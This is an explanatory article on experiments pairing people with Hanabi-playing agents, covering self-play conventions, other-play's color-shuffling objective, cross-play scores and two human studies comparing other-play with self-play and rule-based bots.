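# Experiments pairing people with Hanabi agents: self-play, other-play, off-belief learning and human-regularized training

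## Hanabi, conventions and the ways an agent's teamwork is tested

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which each player can see everyone's cards but their own. The players share one score and may tell each other about their cards only through a limited supply of hints. Antoine Bauza designed the game, which won the Spiel des Jahres, a German game-of-the-year prize, in 2013.

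AI researchers took up Hanabi because its players are partners. Programs had already beaten strong human players at chess, Go and poker, where players compete. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for how well programs work out why a teammate made a move, and they released software in which programs can play it. The best two-player agent (a program that chooses moves) in their comparison averaged 23.92 points out of 25 with a copy of itself as partner. Playing with a person turned out to be a separate problem, and several later experiments have paired people with Hanabi agents to find out whether an agent does better with strangers if its training rules out arbitrary private signals, or if it learns from records of human games.

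### The two-player game

The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards that only their partner can see. Together they build one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card they add, up to a maximum of 25. They share eight hint tokens and three lives.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards a card. Giving a hint uses up a token. The player names one color or one rank that the partner holds and points out every matching card in the partner's hand, so a hint of "red" also reveals that the remaining cards are not red. Players play a card without having seen its face. If it is the next card its color needs, it joins the stack; if not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. Discarding a card restores a token, and so does completing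 a stack with its 5. After a play or a discard, the player draws a replacement.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has taken one more turn. Losing the third life, which players call bombing out, reduces the score to zero under the published rules, though some studies let the team keep its points.

Some mistakes in Hanabi can't be undone. Each color has only two 2s, and once both are in the discard pile, no card above the 1 can score in that color, which loses four points. Each color has only one 5, so a discarded 5 can't be replaced.

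Hints are also scarce, even though the eight tokens are renewable. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team on course for a perfect score can give at most 29. When the deck runs out, the players still hold ten cards, so 40 have left their hands. A perfect score takes 25 plays, and at most two can come in the final turns, so at least 23 of those 40 cards were played and at most 17 were discarded. Eight starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from finished stacks make 29 (the token for the fifth stack comes too late to use). Each of the 25 cards has both a color and a rank to identify. One hint can cover several cards, but the hint that covers the most cards is often not the one that helps on the next turn. A team that wants a high score therefore has to convey more with its hints than their literal content.

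### What a red hint means

Suppose that at the start of a game you see no red card in your partner's hand, and your partner points at one of your cards and says "red". Taken literally, the hint means that this card is red and your other four are not. The only red card the team can play now is a 1, and three of the ten red cards are 1s, so the card is playable with probability 3/10. With probability 7/10, playing it would lose both a life and the card. This includes a 1/10 chance that the card is the only red 5, in which case the best possible score would drop to 24. A player using grounded play, acting only on what hints and visible cards literally reveal, would therefore leave the card in their hand.

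Now suppose you and your partner share a rule that you point out a card by its color only when it can be played at once. The cards and the hint are the same as before, but you now know the card is the red 1, so you play it. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a green card, where "green" also means "playable" under a rule like this. A convention is a shared rule of this kind, which gives an action a meaning beyond what the rules of the game say it reveals.

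The convention works only if both players follow it. If your partner follows it and you don't, the red 1 stays in your hand for a while and the team has used a hint token for little benefit. If you follow it but your partner was only stating a fact, you lose a life seven times in ten. Overreading a hint is the worse error, because losing three lives ends the game.

A hint of "1" needs no convention at the start of the game. Every stack is empty, so any 1 is playable whatever its color, and a grounded player plays it. The same holds later for a 3 if all five stacks stand at 2. A grounded player doesn't need to know both the color and the rank of a card, only enough literal facts to be sure it is safe to play. A hint doesn't always make every card it identifies safe, though. If the opening hint picks out two 1s and you see no others, the second has a one in seven chance of duplicating the color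 of the first, because two of the 14 remaining 1s share it.

A color hint can show a partner which card to play. Suppose the partner holds a red 1 and a yellow 1, and the yellow stack already has its 1. A hint of "1" would identify both cards and leave the partner unsure which to play, whereas "red" would identify only the playable one. Bard and colleagues argue that in such a situation the partner can infer that the red card is playable, because there would be little other reason to mention it. The partner may even infer that another card in the hand is an unplayable 1, since the player giving the hint avoided the obvious choice of "1".

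The players in that example had agreed on nothing beforehand. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners signal playable cards in their first game, and that they confidently play cards they can only partly identify. The line between a convention and ordinary guesswork about a partner's reasons is therefore blurred, which matters when predicting what a stranger will understand. Many newcomers work out unaided that a hinted card is probably worth playing, but other conventions take study. For example, FireFlower, a hand-written program that follows human-style conventions, sometimes discards a card that both players know to be playable, to signal that the partner holds another copy. Conventions can also build on each other. Hu and colleagues describe a player who signals that something else is more urgent by not playing a card just hinted as playable.

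Each such convention limits what else players can signal. Once a color hint means "play this", a player can no longer use one to tell a partner to save a red 5. A signal's value depends on all the situations in which the team uses it, so it is hard to change one convention without disturbing others.

### Why self-play produces private conventions

The usual way to train a Hanabi agent is self-play. The agent plays a huge number of games with copies of itself, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts it toward moves that lead to higher scores. Because both players change together, any signal they use consistently can raise the score, however odd it would look to anyone else. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play its leftmost card, even if that card isn't blue. This hint raises the score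 as well as a more natural signal would.

The code that emerges depends largely on chance during training. Hu and colleagues describe self-play conventions as forming while each agent adapts to its partner's random biases. For example, if an agent has a slight early tendency to play its leftmost card after a blue hint, blue hints become useful when that card is playable. Its partner, a copy of the same agent, starts giving them in that situation, and the habit then succeeds more often. A training run with different random numbers may start from a different habit and settle on a different code.

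Bard and colleagues found such differences when they inspected their Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA), a neural network trained for 20 billion steps. In one run, a hint of any color meant that the partner could discard its fourth card. The partner did so on its next move about 40% of the time, while that discard made up only about 10% of its moves overall. In another run, the agent used different colors to indicate which card to play. The same hint could therefore lead to a discard in one team and a play in the other.

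Bard and colleagues then took the ten best of 50 separately trained two-player ACHA agents and paired them with each other for 1,000 games per pairing. Each agent scored 20 or more with its own copy. Scores fell sharply when an agent played with another of the ten, and some agents scored near zero with every partner but themselves. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since a team that loses all its lives gets zero and misread hints use up lives quickly. Bard and colleagues note that this scoring choice has a considerable effect when partners don't know each other. But it doesn't explain why agents that score 20 or more with their own copies lose all their lives with other partners.

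Hand-written agents can also fail with unfamiliar partners. SmartBot, a rule-based program that does very well when paired with a copy of itself, tracks what each player can know by assuming that everyone else follows its rules. When Bard and colleagues paired it with ACHA, SmartBot crashed because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's code assumes are impossible. After simple fixes, the pair scored zero points.

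### Cross-play and zero-shot coordination

Cross-play means testing an agent with partners it was not trained with, but researchers use the term for two different tests. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use it for pairing agents from separate runs of the same training method. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, use it for play with any partner absent from training, including people.

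Cross-play is meant to measure zero-shot coordination, which is cooperating with a new partner without earlier games together or agreed conventions. The other-play paper presents this as a problem for several firms designing agents, such as self-driving cars, that will meet in situations nobody has specified in advance. The firms may agree on a learning rule, the procedure that turns a game into a strategy, but not on the strategies it produces. They have to decide which learning rule to pick.

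Zero-shot coordination is stricter than ad-hoc teamwork, an older problem in which an agent may adjust to its teammates as it plays. For ad-hoc teamwork, Bard and colleagues recommend first showing the agent ten games that its future teammates have played among themselves. A zero-shot agent sees no such games. Zero-shot coordination is easier in another respect because, as originally defined, it pairs agents trained with the same learning rule, which is not the case when the partner is a person.

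Hu and colleagues reason that if separate runs of a method can't cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with agents from another method, let alone with humans. They therefore treat cross-play between runs of the same method as an easy-to-run proxy, and a high score as a necessary condition for playing well with people. A high score isn't sufficient, however. Rainbow, the other learning agent that Bard and colleagues trained from scratch, converged on nearly the same strategy in every run, mostly using rank hints to indicate that the most recently drawn card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that Rainbow's very short memory limited the strategies available to it. Agents like that will understand each other's hints across runs, but this is little evidence that a person would understand them.

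People also change during a test in a way that a fixed agent doesn't. Hu and colleagues point out in *Off-Belief Learning* that people can adapt to a partner and introduce conventions within a single game. Even a first game between a person and an agent is therefore fully zero-shot only at its beginning.

### Color symmetry and focal points

One source of private conventions has an exact description. Swap the colors throughout a game of Hanabi, so that every red card becomes blue, every blue card green and so on, and nothing of consequence changes. In the other-play paper, a symmetry is a relabeling $\phi$ of a game's states, moves and observations that leaves its workings intact. For the step from state $s$ to state $s'$ after move $a$, this means

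$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a),$$

with matching conditions for the points scored and for what each player sees. In Hanabi the relabelings are the orderings of the five colors, of which there are $5! = 120$, counting the one that changes nothing. Ranks don't qualify, because a 1 has to come before a 2 and there are three 1s but only one 5.

Strategies can be relabeled in the same way. If one agent plays its leftmost card when hinted "blue", and another is identical except that blue and green are swapped, each scores the same with its own copy, so self-play favors neither. Suppose an agent uses each color to indicate a different one of its partner's five card positions. There are 120 such codes, all recolorings of one another. If each were equally likely to emerge from training, two separately trained agents would share a code once in 120 times, and on average they would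 agree on one color out of five. The other-play paper reports such a mismatch. One agent hinted a certain color to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner, from another training run, took it to mean "play the second card".

An agent that respects the symmetry gives no color a special meaning. Other-play aims to produce such agents through a form of self-play in which each partner sees the game under its own random relabeling of the colors. Arbitrary conventions can still survive if they treat all colors alike. ACHA's habit of discarding the fourth card after any color hint is as arbitrary as the blue code, but it works under all 120 relabelings. So does the convention that a color hint means "play this card". Hu and colleagues raise this limitation in presenting off-belief learning, which trains an agent to interpret past actions as if a fixed, simpler policy had chosen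 them. When that simpler policy moves at random, the agent reads nothing into an action beyond its literal content, so its play is grounded. A convention can therefore respect the symmetry without being grounded, as the one in the red-hint example does.

People often coordinate on the very labels that a symmetry-respecting agent has to ignore. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association. Schelling called an answer that stands out without prior arrangement a focal point. In another of his informal trials, 36 of 42 people trying to match a partner on heads or tails chose heads, although neither choice earned more. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested such games in the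 laboratory, and Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden cite their work among experiments in which people matched surprisingly often when only the labels differed. Ignoring color names probably does little harm in Hanabi, because the human-style conventions in FireFlower depend on how long a card has been in the hand and what earlier hints revealed, not on any particular color.

### Scores and ratings

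Experiments with people measure the team's score and the players' opinions of the agent. Scores run from 0 to 25, and are sometimes reported with the share of games that were perfect or that bombed out. They are noisy even when the same two partners play, because the shuffle matters a lot and some decks can't be won. Players report whether they trusted the agent, whether they understood its intentions, how much mental effort it demanded and which agent they would rather play with. Scores and opinions can give different results. Siu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in score between teams with an other-play agent and teams with SmartBot, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot.

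## Other-play against self-play with 20 board-game players

Hu and colleagues explain other-play with a game much simpler than Hanabi. You and a stranger face the same ten levers, and each of you pulls one without talking. If you pull the same lever, you earn a point together; otherwise you earn nothing. The levers have no names or numbers, so you can't guess which one the stranger will choose. You can only pick at random, which matches the stranger's choice one time in ten and earns 0.1 points on average.

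Now suppose that one of the levers is worth only 0.9 points. Two players who could talk beforehand would agree on one of the nine better levers and earn the full point. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match once in nine tries, for an average of 0.11 points. Strangers do best by pulling the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one they can both single out, and they then earn 0.9 points every time.

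Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability $p$ and otherwise picks at random among the nine, the average is

$$0.9p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9},$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The odd lever would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.2, since it just has to beat 1/9.

An agent trained by self-play has no reason to choose the lever worth 0.9, because it and its copy can settle on any of the nine better levers and earn the full point. Hu and colleagues trained agents on the lever game with 30 different random seeds. The self-play agents earned 1.0 with the partner they had trained with but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, while the other-play agents earned 0.9 with both.

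The odd lever resembles a Schelling focal point, except that it stands out because of its payoff rather than a name or a shared memory. People facing a real row of levers might well all pull the first one. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave out cues like position, and their method uses only differences that are part of the game.

### The objective

Write $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ for the average score when the first player follows policy $\pi^1$ and the second follows $\pi^2$. Self-play looks for the joint policy $\pi$, one part for each player, with the highest score:

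$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

Other-play looks for the policy that scores highest when the second player's part goes through a random relabeling first:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, and each relabeling $\phi$ in it is equally likely. In the lever game, the relabelings are the ways of reordering the nine better levers. If a player always pulls the third lever, the relabeled partner pulls each of the nine equally often, so the policy earns 1/9 on average. No relabeling moves the odd lever, so always pulling it earns 0.9. In Hanabi, $\Phi$ contains the 120 orderings of the five colors.

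Hu and colleagues prove that this is the right thing to maximize for strangers who share a learning rule but no labels. The proof starts from the fact that relabeling both players in the same way leaves their score unchanged. You can therefore apply a second random relabeling, $\phi_1$, to both players without affecting the average. The first player now follows $\phi_1(\pi^1)$, and the second follows $\pi^2$ after two relabelings in a row. Two relabelings in a row amount to a single one, and because $\phi$ was random, the result is equally likely to be any member of $\Phi$, whatever $\phi_1$ was. Calling it $\phi_2$ gives

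$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2)).$$

The right-hand side is the average score of two players who each pick a version of the policy independently at random. Two designers without shared labels are in this position. If they have no way to tell which color is "blue", a learning rule that can produce a code based on blue is just as likely to produce the same code based on green, so each designer ends up with a random version. The best they can do is agree on the rule whose random versions score best together, and by the equation above, that rule is other-play. Hu and colleagues call the result the best possible meta-equilibrium, meaning that neither designer would gain by switching to a different learning rule while the other keeps using other-play.

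The argument has a gap when several policies tie. Suppose one policy uses any color hint to mean "play your fifth card" and another uses any color hint to mean "discard your fourth". Both treat the colors alike, and neither is a recoloring of the other. If they score equally well, the objective favors neither, and two separate runs of other-play could settle on different ones. According to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), earlier work had proposed other-play as optimal in the label-free setting, which had only an informal definition until then.

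The proof doesn't cover human partners because it requires both sides to use the same learning rule. For this reason, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) treats play with people as ad-hoc teamwork. Siu and colleagues add that human Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and review their play afterward, which is far from the label-free setting. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether other-play helps with people.

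### Shuffling the colors

Other-play needs no new learning algorithm. In every training game, each player gets its own random ordering of the colors, which it keeps for the whole game. The ordering changes both what the player sees and what its moves do.

In a game where the first player sees the true colors and the second sees red and blue swapped, the first player might point at the second player's leftmost card and hint "blue". The second player receives this as a red hint and also sees the blue stack on the table as red. The swap therefore preserves the hint's literal information. If the blue stack needs a 1, the second player sees a red stack that needs a 1 and knows that its leftmost card is red.

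Other-play training doesn't reinforce private codes based on particular colors. If the first player used a blue hint to mean "discard your first card", the second player might see that hint as red in one game and green in the next. Over many games, each of the first player's color hints reaches its partner as all five colors equally often, so giving blue a special meaning brings no benefit on average.

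*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes a simpler version that shuffles the colors for only one of the two players. This is equivalent to shuffling them for both, by the first step of the proof, because only the difference between the two players' orderings matters.

### Cross-play between separately trained agents

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a self-play method that Hu and Foerster published in 2019. SAD gave the best results of any reinforcement learning agent in Hanabi at the time. They also used a variant, SAD+AUX, in which the network is also trained to predict whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown.

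This gave four training methods, SAD and SAD+AUX each with and without other-play. For each method, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents, with three random seeds for each of four network designs. They then paired each agent with the other 11 from the same method and had every pair play 10,000 games.

| Training method | Self-play | Same-method cross-play | Same-method cross-play without the worst agent |
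|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD+AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD+AUX with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

All four methods score about 24 in self-play, so self-play scores don't predict the differences in cross-play. SAD agents can hardly play with each other in cross-play. Other-play raises their cross-play score by almost 13 points, with almost no loss in self-play.

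The prediction task helped more than other-play did, although it is unrelated to color symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on grounded information and on predictions they are confident in. If so, private color codes are only part of why separately trained agents fail to cooperate, and an agent can become easier to play with just by relying more on what the hints literally reveal.

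The last column of the table shows how much a single agent can affect these averages. Twelve agents form 132 pairings if you count who moves first, and each agent takes part in 22 of them. Working backward from the two cross-play columns, the worst SAD+AUX agent averaged only about half a point with its 11 counterparts, and so did the worst agent trained with SAD and other-play. The worst agent trained with all three ingredients averaged about 20. Adding other-play to SAD+AUX raises cross-play by 4.4 points with all the agents included, but by only 1.4 once the worst agent is gone from each group. Other-play may prevent such failures, but with one failure among 12 agents, it's hard to rule out luck. (The figures without the worst agent are the ones that Siu and colleagues list in their survey of Hanabi agents, so other-play appears there with a cross-play score of 22.5.)

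Network size also mattered. Among the agents trained with SAD and other-play, those with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly with partners from other training runs. With larger networks, different runs began to produce different strategies, and cross-play scores fell. A small network may have less room for elaborate conventions. Bard and colleagues suspected that Rainbow's short memory limited it in a similar way.

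Before other-play, Hu and colleagues tried other ideas, including k-level training, in which the first agent learns to play with a partner that moves at random and each later agent learns to play with the one before it. Their best k-level agents reached a same-method cross-play score of 6.87. A similar scheme, in which each agent learns to play with all the earlier ones, never scored above 2.48. They write that, in hindsight, the lever game explains the failure. With a partner who pulls levers at random, each of the nine better levers earns 0.1 on average and the odd one earns 0.09, so the first agent picks one of the nine. Each later agent copies that choice, but a separate run may start from a different lever.

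### Conventions that survive the shuffle

Other-play removes conventions that single out a color, but many other conventions are possible in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues examined the SAD agent trained with other-play that had the highest cross-play score. They found that its lowest-scoring partner used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card". This rule treats all colors alike, so shuffling the colors in training doesn't remove it.

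Hu and colleagues couldn't simply have shuffled card positions as well as colors. Players who keep their cards in order can tell from a card's position how long they have held it, and human conventions use this information, which a color's name doesn't provide.

Color shuffling also leaves ranks unchanged. The five color hints can then carry only one arbitrary message between them, such as "play your fifth card", while each of the five rank hints can still have its own private meaning. You would therefore expect agents to shift their conventions to ranks, and *K-level Reasoning* reports something like this. Its other-play agents tended to hint the rank of a playable card to tell the partner to play it, and the partner would often play the card without knowing its color. The paper names this agent Rank Bot. A counterpart that relied on color hints was hard to train. It emerged only with an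 extra reward of 0.25 for each color hint, and even then the results could vary between runs.

A person can probably follow a rank convention like this. Beginners already play a hinted 1 at the start of a game, when any 1 is safe, and playing a hinted 3 later is a small extension of that habit.

Color hints are more likely to cause misunderstandings. Hu and colleagues played with an agent trained with SAD and other-play and found that it mostly used color hints to tell its partner to save a card, or to narrow down what a card could be before a rank hint. They note that experienced players don't usually play this way, but they consider it easy to understand. Yet a person who takes "red" to mean "play this card" when the agent meant "save it" will lose a life, and perhaps the only red 5. Similarly, if the person hints "red" to get a red 1 played, the agent may keep the card. Both interpretations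 treat all five colors alike, so other-play doesn't favor the human one.

### Twenty players and two bots

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. The researchers told them nothing about how either bot played or was made. The other-play bot was a SAD+AUX agent with other-play, and the self-play bot came from the code that Hu and Foerster had released with SAD in 2019. For each, Hu and colleagues picked the model with the best cross-play score.

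To limit the effect of the shuffle, Hu and colleagues used each deck twice, once for a person playing with the other-play bot and once for a different person playing with the self-play bot. They also varied which bot came first, so that neither would benefit from the practice people gained in their first game.

People averaged 15.75 points (standard error 1.23) with the other-play bot and 9.15 (standard error 1.18) with the self-play bot. Nine of the 20 games (45%) with the other-play bot ended in bombing out, compared with 17 of 20 (85%) with the self-play bot.

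These averages include the points teams had when they lost their third life, which Hu and colleagues consider fairer for partners who have never met. Under the published rules, a game lost this way scores zero. The other-play average could then be at most 13.75, because teams avoided losing all three lives in 11 of 20 games, and the self-play average at most 3.75, because they did so in only three. The other-play bot was clearly the better partner, but its teams still lost all three lives in nearly half of their games.

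Hu and colleagues compare their result with a hand-written agent that Markus Eger and colleagues designed in 2017 to play well with people. That agent averaged around 15 points with human partners. The players and conditions differed, so the two scores are only roughly comparable, but other-play seems to have produced a learned agent that plays with people about as well as the earlier hand-written one.

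Because both bots played every deck, their scores can also be compared deck by deck. The other-play bot scored higher on 15 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. Hu and colleagues report a one-sided $p$-value of 0.004, and the calculation is easy to repeat. Leave out the two ties, and suppose that each bot was equally likely to come out ahead on each of the other 18 decks. The probability that the other-play bot wins at least 15 of them is

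$$\frac{\binom{18}{15} + \binom{18}{16} + \binom{18}{17} + \binom{18}{18}}{2^{18}} = \frac{816 + 153 + 18 + 1}{262{,}144} \approx 0.0038.$$

This rounds to the published figure. A two-sided test, which also allows for the self-play bot being better, doubles the p-value to about 0.0075. Even if both ties count as losses for the other-play bot, the chance of 15 or more wins in 20 is only about 0.02.

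The test treats the decks as independent, but they aren't fully independent because each person appears in two of the comparisons. A strong player helps the other-play bot on one deck and the self-play bot on another, so differences in skill should tend to even out the count and are unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as 15 to 3.

### How many decks?

Siu and colleagues, who later tested the same kind of bot with 29 people, describe this experiment differently. They write that Hu and colleagues used "only two deck seeds" (a seed fixes the order of the shuffled deck) and so explored a relatively narrow part of the game. They give this as their reason for not controlling the decks in their own study. The claim appears in both their July 2021 preprint and the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

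Siu and colleagues' report that the experiment used two decks doesn't fit the paper by Hu and colleagues. Twenty people played two games each, for a total of 40, and each deck was used for two games, so there were 20 decks. The paper plots one point per seed, and its 15 wins, two ties and three losses also add up to 20 comparisons, whereas two decks would have allowed only two. Siu and colleagues must be describing the same experiment, because they quote the same average scores, rounded to 15.8 and 9.2. They may have misread the sentence explaining that two different people played each seed. They also describe the fifth-card convention as a signal to discard the card, whereas Hu and colleagues describe it as a signal to play it.

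Twenty decks are a small sample of Hanabi's possible shuffles, but both bots played all of them, so an easy or unwinnable deck would have affected both.

### Does cross-play predict play with people?

The self-play bot bombed out in 17 of its 20 games with people, even though it passes the same-method cross-play check that Hu and colleagues use as an easier substitute for human tests. It scored 23.99 with its own copy and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, whereas the basic SAD agents fell to 2.52 in cross-play.

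The difference between the two bots was 6.6 points with people but much smaller in cross-play. SAD+AUX agents with other-play averaged 22.07 with each other, about one point more than the self-play bot's 20.99. This comparison slightly disadvantages other-play because its average includes partners with different network designs. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports 23.0 for an other-play agent paired with others from the same method, which would make the cross-play difference two points.

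One failed attempt that Hu and colleagues describe suggests how this can happen. They trained two populations of four agents each, and every agent played only with others in its population. Agents from different populations scored about 20 points together, so they cooperated well by the cross-play standard. But the two populations used color hints quite differently, and both gave particular colors special meanings. Hu and colleagues attribute the high scores to the agents seldom giving color hints, and they report that people would find these agents hard to play with.

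Human partners give color hints, and an agent that rarely receives them from other agents may respond in an idiosyncratic way that cross-play never exposed. The self-play bot could have had the same weakness, which would explain why it did so well with other agents but so badly with people. This is a guess, because Hu and colleagues don't report which hints people gave in the test or how the bots responded.

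An agent's cross-play score within its own method has also been a poor guide to its score with other methods. Siu, Peña and colleagues paired Hanabi agents that included hand-written programs, several kinds of learned agents and a bot that moves at random. Their other-play agent scored 23.9 in self-play and 23.0 with other runs of its own method, but averaged only 16.4 with agents from other methods. An off-belief learning agent scored higher than the other-play agent within its own method, at 23.9, but lower with other methods, at 13.5. Same-method cross-play scores correlated only weakly, at 0.23, with how people rated the agents as teammates.

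People scored higher with the other-play bot, but it is hard to tell how much the color shuffle contributed, because other differences between the two bots could have affected how well they played with people. Hu and colleagues trained the other-play bot themselves, using twice as many processors to generate games as the original SAD setup, and chose it from 12 agents with four different network designs. They downloaded the self-play bot, already trained, from an earlier project.

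The experiment also tested only one bot of each kind. With 20 players and 20 decks, it is unlikely that this other-play bot beat this self-play bot by chance, but the experiment did not measure how much other-play bots vary from one training run to the next. In cross-play, the agents trained with SAD and other-play varied widely, and the worst averaged only about half a point with its counterparts. Agents also trained on the prediction task, as the tested bot was, varied much less. In the abstract in the proceedings of ICML, a machine learning conference, Hu and colleagues state without qualification that other-play agents score higher with people than self-play agents. In another version of the abstract, they call the human results preliminary, which better suits a comparison between two individual bots.

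Hu and colleagues could have run a closer comparison with agents they had already trained. For the cross-play table, they had trained 12 SAD+AUX agents with other-play and 12 without it, using the same network designs and hardware for both groups. The two groups' self-play scores differed by only 0.03 points. If people had played with several agents from each group, the color shuffle would have been the only systematic difference between the groups.

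## Other-play against a rule-based bot with 29 players

People scored higher with Hu and colleagues' other-play bot than with a self-play bot, but a self-play bot is easier to beat than a hand-written program whose hints people can follow. In 2021, Siu and colleagues, mostly at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, paired 29 people with the same type of other-play bot and with SmartBot, a rule-based bot. They expected people to score higher with the other-play bot and to like it more, but they found no clear difference in score, and people preferred SmartBot.

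### Earlier tests of hand-written agents

Two groups had already tested hand-written agents on a larger scale. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) paired 224 people with its agents in 1,211 games. The intentional agent chooses an action for its partner, then picks a hint to suggest it. People scored significantly higher with this agent than with simpler ones. A survey of Hanabi agents by Siu and colleagues lists its average score as 15.0 with people and 12.6 with a copy of itself.

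Eger and colleagues later released their game logs, including some games they collected after writing the paper. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) used these logs to test whether an agent's choices conveyed more than the literal content of its hints. For every card a person played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. They compared this with how often the plays failed. A gap between the two indicates that the agent's choices conveyed something extra, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how much.

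The logs cover three hand-written agents. One of them, Outer, gives informative hints but doesn't reason about what they will make the partner do. The other two choose hints by reasoning about intent. Judging by the literal information alone, about 41% of people's plays with Outer would be expected to fail, and 34% did. With the better of the other two agents, the expected rate was about 39%, but only 14% failed. The difference between this agent and Outer also held when Fukushima and colleagues compared games by the same person, which matters because two of the 228 people in the logs made 53% of the human plays.

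Claire Liang and colleagues (2019) built an agent on the similar idea that a hint should imply more than its literal meaning. It also averaged about 15 points with people. In 246 completed surveys, 41% of the people who played with this agent thought their partner was human, compared with 24% for an agent that gave whichever hint removed the most uncertainty.

For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on Hanab.live, a website for playing Hanabi. The hand-written agents scored only a little lower, although the players and conditions differed.

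### How SmartBot works

The programmer Arthur O'Dwyer wrote SmartBot. It tracks what both players know about each card and adds what only it can see. Suppose you both know that one of SmartBot's cards is the yellow 4 or the yellow 5, and the yellow stack has reached 4, so one of the two yellow 4s is on the table. If the other is in your hand, SmartBot can see it and you can't. SmartBot then deduces that its own card is the 5 and plays it without needing another hint from you.

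When Bard and colleagues paired SmartBot with a copy of itself, it averaged 22.99 points and got a perfect score in 29.6% of games. In two-player games, they let it make uncertain plays that might lose a life, because this raised its average score and its share of perfect games.

SmartBot also draws conclusions from its partner's moves, assuming that the partner follows the same rules. If the partner doesn't, SmartBot can form false beliefs, which makes it a risky partner for a stranger. It may even conclude that one of its cards can't be any card in the deck. Siu and colleagues found no earlier test of SmartBot with people. They chose it because it had the highest self-play score of any rule-based agent and its code was available.

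SmartBot likely has an advantage in playing with people because a person wrote its rules. O'Dwyer's simpler bots give hints about playable cards and warn about valuable ones, much as people do, and SmartBot appears to build on those bots.

### Three games with each bot

Twenty-nine adults played from home over video calls, in sessions of about 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Each received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50. After a short practice game, each person played three games with one bot and then three with the other. Siu and colleagues varied which bot came first and didn't tell participants which was which. Hengyuan Hu, the first author of the other-play paper, supplied the other-play bot, which was a SAD+AUX agent.

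After each game, participants rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions" and "I do not trust the agent," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two bots, also on a seven-point scale. They also rated their own experience with Hanabi, and most put themselves near the top of the scale.

The design gives more information per person than the 20-player study did, with six games instead of two and ratings as well as scores. But the two bots didn't play the same decks, so some of the difference between their scores comes from the shuffle.

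### No clear difference in score

Siu and colleagues analyzed the scores with a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effects of the bot, the player's experience and the order of play while allowing for some people generally scoring higher than others. They found no significant effect of the bot (p = 0.709) or of self-rated experience (p = 0.221).

A p-value of 0.709 means the data are compatible with no difference in score, but they may also be compatible with a difference large enough to matter. Checking this requires the average score with each bot and a confidence interval for the difference. Siu and colleagues plot the scores, but their text gives neither the averages nor the interval.

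They do describe the players whose totals differed most between the bots, which is enough to calculate a minimum for the uncertainty. One person scored 57 points more over three games with SmartBot. Four others scored at least 28 points more with the other-play bot, and the next five differed by at least 17 points in either direction. Even if everyone else's two totals differed by the same amount, adding as little spread as possible, a 95% confidence interval for the average difference would extend about 2.2 points per game in each direction, and the real interval is probably wider.

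The study could therefore easily have missed a two-point difference, the size of the gap between the earlier hand-written agents' 15 points and the 17 points that pairs of people average online. It would have been more likely to detect a difference like the 6.6 points between Hu and colleagues' two bots. A single player, the one with the 57-point difference, also moved the average by about 0.7 points per game in SmartBot's favor.

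The only factor with a significant effect on score was whether a game came in the first or second set of three. Scores were an estimated 5.28 points higher in the second set (p = 0.009, 95% interval roughly 1.3 to 9.2). Siu and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned. The second set brought a new bot, so people can't have improved just by getting used to one partner's habits, but they may have become more comfortable with the software or with playing a machine. Scores also tended to rise from game to game within a set, which could reflect learning about the particular bot, but this trend fell just short of significance (p = 0.061).

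### High scores with a disliked partner

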